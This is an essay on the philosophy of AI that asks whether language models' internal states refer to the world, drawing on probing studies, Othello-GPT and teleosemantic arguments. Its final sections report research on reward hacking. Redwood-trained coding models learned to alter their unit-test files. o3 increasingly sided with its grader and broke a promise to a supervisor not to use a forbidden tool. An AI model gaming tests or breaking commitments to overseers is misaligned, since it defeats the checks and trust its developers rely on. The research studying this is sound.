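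Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace Piantadosi and Hill's view of meaning to conceptual-role semantics, the theory that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. A state might mean rain because it follows from the thought that it is pouring and leads to the thought that the streets are wet. The theory works better for "justice" than for "red" or "near". Even Chalmers, who bases many concepts on inference, bases those two on perception.

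One objection is that such meanings would be unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, a single new sentence could change every meaning in the language, and no two speakers would ever mean the same thing. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2025), in *Distributional semantics, holism, and the instability of meaning*, tested how serious this is by building two small language models from growing collections of text. They argue that only changes in the distances between words could interfere with communication, so it does not matter if all the words move together. Those distances changed less for words that people used often and consistently.

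Even if meanings are stable in this way, the grounding problem remains. "It is raining in Lagos" becomes false when the rain stops, whether or not any relation between words changes.

### Matching one language with another

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential meaning, which relates pieces of text to each other, from referential meaning, which relates text to the world. Søgaard reads Piantadosi and Hill as granting language models only inferential meaning, and argues that models have both. One piece of evidence is that software can build a bilingual dictionary without seeing any translations.

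Suppose that in English text "drizzle" is 1 unit from "rain" and 9 from "trumpet", and that "rain" is 8 from "trumpet". In text from an unknown language, the word x is 8 units from y and 9 from z, and y is 1 from z. Only one pairing preserves all the distances: x is "trumpet", y is "rain" and z is "drizzle". Researchers have matched thousands of words at a time this way. Others have found simple mappings from word vectors to image vectors and to recordings of brain activity. Søgaard argues that none of this would work if models had learned only relations between words.

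The dictionaries suggest that the structure of text is not specific to one language, most likely because speakers of both languages live in the same world and talk about many of the same things. But a dictionary connects words with other words, and the other mappings connect them with images or brain recordings, which are also representations. Søgaard accepts this, and claims firm support only for "weak" referential semantics, which connects a model's states with some representation of the world rather than with the world itself. Researchers also found these mappings by studying the models from outside. A model can answer a question about drizzle without consulting a German dictionary or a set of photographs, so a mapping may have nothing to do with what the model's states are about.

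Søgaard does not think that structure alone fixes reference in every case. Colour concepts could get their reference from structure, while proper names more naturally get theirs from chains of use between speakers.

### Newman's objection

The distances 1, 8 and 9 also fit three villages on a straight road, with one kilometre between the first two and eight between the second and third. So the distances alone cannot make a state be about rain. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a more general point against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world.

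Three mugs on a shelf would work as well as the villages. We can pair the red one with "drizzle", the blue one with "rain" and the green one with "trumpet". If we define mug-distance as a relation that is 1 between red and blue, 8 between blue and green, and 9 between red and green, the mugs have the same structure as the words.

This always works. Take any set of internal states with distances d(a, b), and any collection of at least as many objects. Let f assign a different object to each state, and define a relation on the objects by

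d′(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b).

The match is perfect whatever the objects are. If any relation counts, a part of the world needs only enough members to share a model's structure. This construction resembles the permutation that made "Lagos" refer to Accra, except that the new referents need not be cities.

Søgaard replies that we cannot invent the distance between a model's vectors, because it is the cosine. That fixes the relation in the model, but mug-distance is a relation in the world. Søgaard also points out that the match between a model and the world is at best a homomorphism, a looser kind of match in which several states can correspond to one object. This does not help either, because every exact match is also a homomorphism, so Newman's construction still produces one. A better reply is that the relations in the world must be ones we recognise, such as distance in space or time, and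 mug-distance is not one of them.

If we choose the outside relation in advance, a match is no longer trivial. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to pair 18 colour terms with 18 colours, and in nearly all of them the distances between the terms' vectors will correspond poorly to how different the colours look. But the theory then needs more than structure, because it has to explain why some relations count and others do not. If the reason is that we find them easy to interpret, the model's content depends on us, which Harnad wanted to avoid. Distance along a road is also an ordinary relation, so the villages are still a problem.

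### Two tests

Iwan Williams thinks we can answer Newman by asking how a system uses a match. The standard example is a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells". Each of these is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so relations among the cells mirror relations among places. On several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal. It would get lost if the cells were connected differently.

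Williams uses Shea's theory to draw two tests from examples like this. The first is whether the system's processing depends on the internal relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second test is whether the system's success depends on how well the internal relation matches the one in the world. Activity in a frog's brain could by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's behaviour depended on that activity, its success in catching flies would not depend on how well the activity matched those distances.

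Mug-distance fails the second test because the mugs make no difference to how well a language model answers questions. A match can also fail less obviously. If a model's states match patterns in text, and those patterns match the world, the states will match the world too. But the match with the text might explain everything the model does, making the match with the world only a by-product.

Søgaard thinks language models already meet Shea's conditions, partly because studies have found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of databases of facts. This is weak evidence, since better training could improve both the performance and the match. Williams argues we have to test each match separately, and discusses experiments on colours, places and capital cities.

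### Colour terms

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models represent colour terms with how people perceive colours. They took the 18 most common terms from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English each named 330 colour samples. They gave each term an average position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which larger distances correspond to larger perceived differences.

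They then put the terms into BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models from 2018 to 2020. In the most controlled version, each term appeared in the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and they averaged the resulting vectors. They compared each model's similarities for the 153 pairs of terms with those from CIELAB, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if they put any two pairs in the same order only half the time.

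In BERT's best layer, τ was 0.24, so the lists put about 62% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The match was modest but statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. They also fitted a linear mapping from the vectors to the colour coordinates. In BERT's best layer, this mapping explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than one fitted to shuffled colours.

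Much simpler methods also matched the colours. Static vectors from fastText reached a τ of 0.23, and even vectors based on how often a colour term occurs within three words of other words reached 0.17. RoBERTa did better, at 0.33, when given the colour terms without a surrounding sentence. But word statistics alone contain a good deal of information about how colours look.

Some invented numbers show how a match with colour could be a by-product:

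| Pair | Difference in appearance | Difference in word use | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Orange and grey | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Red and grey | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Red and green | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The distances in the model come entirely from word use. "Red" and "green" are close together because people use both to talk about traffic lights, apples and political parties. Yet the distances match the colours' appearance in four of the six possible comparisons between pairs, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Researchers who looked only at this match might conclude that the model represents colours.

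Abdou and colleagues found a sign of the same thing in the real models. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. We would expect this if the vectors follow how a word is used, rather than how the colour looks, where the two differ.

The experiment doesn't pass either of Williams's tests, since nobody changed the relations inside the models or measured whether the match with colour helped them do anything. That does not prove that the states are only about words. People blind from birth also learn which colours are similar mostly from what others say, and we would not conclude that their word "red" is about word statistics. Xie and Alanwar note that what blind people know about animals' appearance mostly agrees with what sighted people know, though least well for colour. However, blind people can already think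 about the surfaces that others call red, because they touch them and know where they are. The question is whether a text-only model has any thoughts of that kind.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside language models. They gave models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, and recorded the activations that each name produced. Most of their results come from Meta's Llama-2 models. They used existing models, so any geography they found came from ordinary training on text. Iwan Williams mistakenly describes the models as having been trained on the study's data.

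They did train probes, which are simple programs that try to predict a fact from a model's activations. If A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates, a probe looks for weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalizes large weights. With the largest Llama-2 model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places left out of its training data, and for about 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. For the coordinates of places within New York City, the figure was only 36%. More complicated probes did little better.

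A probe can be accurate even if the model contains no map. If the model records only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its own training data where each country lies and put every place in the middle of the right one. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in a particular country out of the probes' training data, then tested the probes on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This share was 7% when the training data included the country and 16% when it did not, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as only weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography.

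Later work supports their caution. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the test on the same data with static word vectors, which reproduced much of the result. The language models did better mainly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century, rather than at arranging them within that country or century. We would expect this from word statistics, because the languages and institutions that people mention along with a place are usually common to the whole country. Much of the remaining advantage came from working out which person or place a name referred to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which remove that ambiguity, did as well as the smallest Llama-2 model at predicting years of death.

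Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such maps come from. Models' representations of the months form a circle. The researchers found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, so January and March occur together as often as June and August. They proved that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word vectors. When a table of counts has this form and neighbouring months occur together most often, its broadest patterns are the waves cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), where m is the number of the month. Using these two waves as coordinates places the months on a circle.

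The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the word statistics. For months, this variable could be the time of year, since "snow" would still connect January with February. So the match between the model and the calendar may be a by-product of word statistics that the calendar partly shapes.

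Rhee (2026) takes this as a reason not to treat patterns in text as an alternative to reference in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee holds that training turns the traces of the world in people's language into relations among numbers, and that this could give a model a derivative kind of reference, though not the kind people have.

But then the history of the text, and not its pattern alone, connects it with the world. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A model could learn that map the same way it learns a map of Nigeria. The map of Nigeria is of a real place because people who had been there, or had heard from others who had, wrote some of the text.

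Some evidence suggests that models use what they have learned about places and dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark held a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. In a 2023 study that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations for a city in two other models. Moving them away from the values that a probe associated with the city's real coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped slightly.

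These results partly pass the first test, because changing the activations changed the answers. They are also relevant to the second, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the match with geography to a match with word statistics. Moving a city's activations away from its true location probably also moves them away from the words that usually go with its country, and either change could explain the errors.

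### Capital cities

Even simple word vectors can connect countries with their capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a language model can use similar arithmetic when it answers a question.

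Researchers gave GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. At each layer, they worked out which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The word was "Poland" in the middle layers and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19, because that layer added a vector to the model's existing state.

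Merullo and colleagues then inserted the same vector into unrelated text, such as the words "table mug free China" repeated several times. This text has nothing to do with capitals, but the model now predicted "Beijing". Across the countries and territories they tested, the vector raised the correct capital from roughly tenth to third place on average among the model's predictions. But the capital came first only 21.3% of the time, and in about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals.

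The effect on capitals was smaller in GPT-J, a larger model. But *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a different country-capital vector working in GPT-J in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, the model completed "When you think of Netherlands, you think of" with "Amsterdam".

Williams treats these experiments as suggestive evidence on the first test. If the model gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by the same step that takes it from "China" to "Beijing", its processing depends on a relation between vectors, not just on each vector separately. The many failures show that this step is at most part of how the model finds capitals. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of such a step for relations in which one item goes with several others.

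The experiments fail the second test. The same method produced a vector for capitalising words, which put the right answer first 53.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the vector for capital cities. Since capitalisation is a relation between written words, we cannot tell from the capital-city vector's success whether it represents a relation between places or between words.

### A board game

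Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and its main training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received a board or the rules.

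After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In the best layer the probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal in the new position. The new predictions had 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions in that position. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, with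 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model could not have learned what to do in those positions by memorizing similar games.

Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes to find the board in the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A simple linear probe for this distinction was up to 99.6% accurate. They could also change a disc's owner in the model by adding a vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change.

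They also found that in the second half of the game, the model often settled on the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board, so it probably also uses shortcuts. But changing the board still changed its moves late in the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and confirmed that they learn the layout of the board. The board features they learned were also similar across models.

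Othello-GPT passes the first test, because its predictions depend on the relations among its states for different squares. It also seems to pass the second, because if we alter its record of the board, it predicts moves that fit the altered position and so makes mistakes in the actual game.

But the game is an unusual world. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical boards or discs for the model's states to be about. The position also follows from the moves and the rules. Unlike a report of rain in Lagos, which can be wrong about the weather, a list of moves cannot be wrong about the position it produces. We therefore cannot ask whether the model's success depends on the board or on the patterns in the moves, because the board is a summary of those patterns.

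Newman's objection applies here too, on a small scale. If we rotate the board 180°, every legal game remains legal, so the corner A1 has the same role in the game as the opposite corner, H8. Structure alone therefore cannot determine which of the two corners a state is about. The state is about A1 because it responds to the token for A1, and that token stands for A1 because the researchers assigned it to that corner.

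### Lagos or Abuja?

To test whether a model relies on the world or on word statistics, we need cases where the two differ. Williams suggests that "Nigeria" may occur more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", the capital, and "Australia" more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's vectors so that the relation between France and Paris also holds between Nigeria and Abuja, and, in a separate test, between Nigeria and Lagos. If the Abuja adjustment improved the model's performance more than the Lagos adjustment, this would be evidence that the model relies on a match with real capitals.

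None of the experiments on colours, places or capitals made this comparison. They also used models that are now old and small, so a current model might well do better. The result would depend on what counts as good performance. For a model that has only learned to predict text, performing well may not be the same as giving true answers. Even such a model might rely on real capitals. In Williams's example, a model starts with the correct capital and then changes its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

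A mechanism can also help a model succeed without that being the reason training kept it. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism helps from why training kept it. In a pilot study of word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to performance, but could not establish whether training had kept it for that reason.

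## Does training give a model's states the function of tracking the world?

Whether a mechanism helps a model succeed depends on what counts as success. Iwan Williams imagines a case in which the same answer succeeds by one standard and fails by another. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first, and most go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the language model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. The model has failed if its task is to answer questions correctly, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

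Both descriptions fit what the model does. On theories of selected function, its training history determines which one is correct, and therefore what content its internal states have. If training kept a state because it tracked Poland's capital, that state would now be wrong, but it would still be right if training kept it because it tracked which word follows "The capital of Poland is".

### One answer, two tasks

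Williams looks for the model's task in its training, much as Shea looks for a frog's task in whatever made its behaviour persist. Pre-training rewards a match with existing text, true or false. Suppose that after the move 95% of new texts say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków". A model that gives the two words those probabilities has an average error (cross-entropy) of about 0.20, while a model that has learned the truth and reverses them has an average error of about 2.85. Further pre-training on these texts would therefore push the second model back towards "Warsaw". Williams concludes that a model with no other training has the task of predicting text, and that answering "Warsaw" counts as a success.

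Post-training can change this. If human raters mark down an answer because it is false, and the training algorithm then makes such answers less likely, the falsehood is part of the reason the model's behaviour changed. Williams therefore thinks a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure. The difference also affects how we should interpret experiments. When Chen and colleagues shifted the activations for a city, they scored the models on whether they still named the right country. Those models had only learned to predict text, so Williams argues that the right measure was how probable their answers were as text.

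The philosopher Patrick Butlin had earlier drawn a similar distinction. On his account, what a system's states represent depends on the function of the whole system, because that function determines which information would help it succeed. A medical chatbot succeeds only if it recommends the right treatment, which depends on whether the user has a rash. It will therefore probably contain states that track the condition of the user's skin, even though it receives only text. GPT-3's function was to continue text, so its success depended on the word "rash" and not on whether anyone had a rash.

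GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without seeing any examples first, which might suggest that it represented more than text. Butlin attributes such success to the fact that common sentences tend to be true, and expects GPT-3 to repeat common mistakes too. Butlin also holds that the content of an artefact's states can depend only on the performance that guided its makers, not on uses people find for it later, so entering GPT-3 in a quiz would not change what its states represent. Today's chatbots are mostly language models with extra training, so Butlin's line between two kinds of system now falls between two stages in training a single system.

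### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026) that language models can represent the world even without cameras or bodies. They take two conditions for representation from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

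They think that the information condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model is one more link in such a chain. The function condition is harder, because a model's immediate function is to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can also have further functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Their main argument has five steps:

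1. People write partly in response to the world, so text carries information about the world, and a model's states can pick this information up.
2. Post-training is a kind of selection. It strengthens the states that make raters' preferred answers more likely.
3. Raters prefer accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world and not only on other text.
4. Post-training therefore keeps some states because they carry information about the world, which gives them the function of carrying it.
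5. States that have this function, and that the model uses in producing its answers, are about the world.

They illustrate this with direct preference optimization, a common method that works on pairs of answers to the same question. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce

−ln σ(β [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))]).

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is its probability of giving that answer before this stage of training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start p equals p₀, so the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B reduces the error to about 0.22. In their example, judges rank answers only by accuracy, so the algorithm strengthens whatever in the model leads to accurate answers.

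The conclusion covers only subjects on which raters cared about accuracy, and it does not require the model to always be right. On this view, the state behind "Warsaw" carried correct information when training strengthened it, and it misrepresents Poland now that the capital has moved. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, because answers affect the people who use them.

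Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model's states have content, when that stage is not what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is separate from whether its states have content. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might perform impressively without having any such states.

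This answers Grindrod's objection as stated, but another difficulty arises because post-training comes late. A model probably connects "Poland" with "Warsaw" before post-training begins, and perhaps no rater sees a question about Poland. Post-training could still have selected the connection indirectly, if the model finds all capitals by the same mechanism and raters rewarded its answers about France and Peru. But if the model stores each capital separately, post-training may not have selected the connection for Poland at all. The argument therefore depends on how a particular model works. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments on capitals, a shared step worked for some countries and failed for many others.

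### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough:

1. People can express the same fact in a great many ways, so there are far more possible texts than there are facts behind them.
2. A network of limited size can therefore predict text more cheaply by keeping track of those facts than by memorising sequences of words.
3. Training favours the cheaper method, so it tends to keep states that track the facts.
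4. States that training kept for this reason have the function of tracking the facts.

Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways of asking for a capital. A model would have to store 200,000 items to memorise every combination, but only 1,200 if it stored the capitals and the ways of asking separately. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a mathematical result that minimising the error in predicting the next token is equivalent to compressing text as efficiently as possible.

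Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, which learned to track the board from lists of moves. They limit the argument to such narrow domains because most text follows few strict rules. A further problem is that efficiency does not determine what the model stores, since storing 200 pairs of words, such as "Poland" and "Warsaw", would be just as efficient.

In the Warsaw case, the best guide to what people will write after the move is where most writers think the capital is, rather than where it actually is. The capital affects their texts almost entirely through their beliefs, just as a worm affects a toad's visual system only through light. If tracking the capital helps a model predict text, tracking those beliefs will help at least as much. In Othello, the moves determine the position, so there is no such gap.

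Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a task that involves the world. In one experiment they mention, researchers gave a model colour words paired with numerical colour codes, and the model had to use these pairs to work out the codes for other words. Whether its answers are right depends on what the colours are like. However, a model's weights do not change while it processes a prompt, so it is less clear that anything has selected the states it uses.

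The two arguments can give different results for identical models. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model that has been through both pre-training and post-training, and another that has only been pre-trained but has the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. The second model lacks any content that depends on post-training. If Poland moved its capital, both models would still answer "Warsaw". The first could then be wrong about Poland, but the second would only be right about text unless pre-training had also given it states about Poland.

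### Facts or beliefs about the facts?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) applies the same teleosemantic standard but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in their writing and ratings. The paper does not conclude from this that models understand nothing, because it also argues that understanding does not require states directed at the world.

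Cojocariu (2026) raises a related objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that a language model gets its connection to the world from human raters. Teleosemantics became plausible as a theory of animals that evolved to find food and escape danger, and Cojocariu thinks it explains much less about systems selected for using language well. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly points out that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort them.

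We can test the objection as we tested the toad, by changing one link at a time. If Poland moves its capital and the rater doesn't hear about it, the rater will still prefer "Warsaw". If the capital stays where it is but the rater believes a false report that it moved to Kraków, the rater will prefer "Kraków". In both cases, the reward depends on what the rater believes. The formula for preference training distinguishes the two answers only by which one the rater preferred, and has no term for where the capital actually is.

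Three possible contents for the state behind "Warsaw" therefore give different verdicts, even though the model's answer is always the same:

| What the state tracks | The capital moves, and almost nobody hears | The capital moves, and raters hear but most writers do not | The capital stays, but everyone believes it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual next word | Right | Right | Wrong |
| What raters believe | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
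| The actual capital | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

This is a serious problem for the inference from "raters prefer accurate answers" to "training keeps states because they carry information about the world". Raters prefer answers they believe are accurate. Those answers are usually accurate, but this overlap does not determine what function a state has, just as the overlap between the frog's food and small dark things does not.

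However, the objection may also rule out ordinary learning at school. A pupil who writes "Warsaw" in a geography test gets a mark if the teacher believes it is correct, yet we do not conclude that the pupil has learned about the teacher's beliefs instead of Poland. One possible reply is that the pupil, unlike a text-only model, has also learned about places through experiences such as finding the way home, where a mistake has consequences whatever anyone believes.

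Coelho Mollo and Millière could also appeal to what the ratings are for. On Neander's theory, the toad's responses to light were a means of responding to worms. Developers likewise collect ratings as a means of getting true answers, and they may retrain a model or replace raters when they discover mistakes. The facts would then affect the model through a longer process than a single round of ratings. How much they affect it depends on how often developers find mistakes, which will vary by subject.

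Even if the objection succeeds, it does not show that a model's states are only about words. A state that tracks people's belief that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is about that belief rather than about Poland, but a belief is still something outside language.

### Rewards that no rater decides

The claim that fine-tuning directs a model towards human beliefs assumes that the reward depends on somebody's judgement. In some post-training, the reward depends instead on software that checks the result. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. The training software runs the model's program on some lists and gives a reward if the numbers come out in order. The reward would be the same even if every engineer in the company wrongly believed that the model's program was broken.

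This training gives full reward to a program that works, even an unusual one, and none to a program that crashes, even if it looks like thousands of others, so it does not simply favour common sequences of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that models learn to predict tokens throughout their training, even when engineers train them to answer questions. That reasonably describes training on sample answers, which the model has to match, but here there is no sample program to match. The model still produces tokens one at a time, but which tokens training makes more likely depends on the result of running the program.

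Proofs are an even clearer example. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules. Barring faults in the checker, a proof is rewarded if and only if it is valid. If a state persists because it helps a model find valid steps, it most plausibly tracks which steps are valid. The objection therefore does not hold for all fine-tuning.

It succeeds better for the question about Poland. A program can check where the capital is only by comparing the answer with a list, not by running the answer. If somebody wrote "Warsaw" on the list before the move, the program will go on rewarding "Warsaw", so the reward depends on what that person believed. Automatic checking can avoid this for some facts about the world, since a rain gauge could show whether yesterday's forecast for Lagos was right. But the program would then reward agreement with the gauge, which raises the same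 problem as the skylight machine that engineers adjusted to match a water sensor.

Checks on programs can have a similar gap. Programmers often use unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the training rewarded any solution that passed its unit tests, and both models learned to change the test files.

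These models succeeded in training when the tests passed, whether or not their programs worked. By the standard we applied to the toad, any state that training kept because it helped them succeed tracks whether the tests will pass. Whether the tests will pass is a fact about files on a computer, not a word statistic or a human belief, but it isn't what the engineers wanted the model to track. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a 2026 summary of their work that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because its training is so unlike human learning. A state that means roughly "this will pass" might be a modest example, since it would apply to both good programs and altered tests.

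### Learning to side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied whether training teaches models to do what their developers intend or what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, models that learned either one behave identically. The researchers therefore changed what a model had learned about the two so that they conflicted.

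They wrote thousands of imitation articles, memos and textbook passages and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that did not mention these preferences, and calculated

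gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers included users' preferences because otherwise a model might use comprehensions only because it inferred that users liked them too.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early version to the late one. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little.

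In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not complete its task without the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | After reading that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | After reading the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

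The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also compared Redwood's two models with the originals. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The main limitations are that the o3 results come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

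These results show that information about the grader can affect what a model does in situations the documents did not describe, and that this effect grew during o3's training. Comparing early and late versions is useful for a theory of selected function because it shows what changed while the grader determined which behaviour was reinforced. But the comparison does not show that the tendency grew because it was rewarded, and Quigley and Maynard's distinction implies that showing this would take further evidence.

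The results also do not show what the model's states are about. Suppose we taught a model that Poland's capital had moved to Kraków, but the grader still accepted only "Warsaw". If the model answered "Warsaw", it would be following the grader, but it might still correctly represent Kraków as the capital. What a model pursues is distinct from what its states represent, and a model that gives false answers to match a grader may have to keep track of the truth as well.

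A similar difficulty arises with the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking partly in terms of whether a model represents its grader, but they measure changes in its behaviour. Those changes are consistent with states about graders and with states about descriptions of graders in texts. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that altering an internal state associated with grading in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the state affects the model's behaviour, but it could still have any of several contents.

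Behaviour can rule out some hypotheses about content. If a state had no effect on a model's answers about capitals, it could hardly have the function of helping the model give them. But two models with identical weights and different histories would behave identically in every experiment. So if history determines content, we also need to know how a model came to behave as it does.

### Functions from use

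*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, questions whether history determines content at all. A thing's etiological functions come from its causal history, as selected functions do. The abstract argues that because AI systems are artefacts, their functions may depend instead on what people intend them to do. It proposes that a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that.

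On this view, it does not matter whether the model in the Warsaw case had any post-training. If a company deploys it to answer questions about geography, that is its function, and answering "Warsaw" is a failure. Butlin would have called this a use that somebody found for the model later, which could not determine its content.

Engineers do not design the individual parts of a neural network and usually do not know what they do. The abstract mentions an argument that such parts therefore cannot get functions from anyone's intentions. It replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know these structures existed, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals' function was to form the structures, because that helped the concrete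 survive. In the same way, the function of a part of a network is whatever it does that helps the system do what people use it for.

A state with either a deployment function or an etiological function can malfunction, and so can misrepresent. The abstract claims that deployment functions better explain what researchers want to explain. People who study the insides of models usually want to predict and fix failures in the tasks we now use the models for, and the history of training may have little to do with those tasks.

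Redwood's models are a problem for this claim. Nobody deploys a model to alter its own tests, so a state that helps it find the test files contributes nothing to its deployment function. We can say the model fails as a programmer, but we also want to know how it became so good at altering tests when nobody asked it to. An account based on training can explain this, because training rewarded altering the tests. To predict a model's failures, we sometimes need to find out what it learned to do instead of its job.

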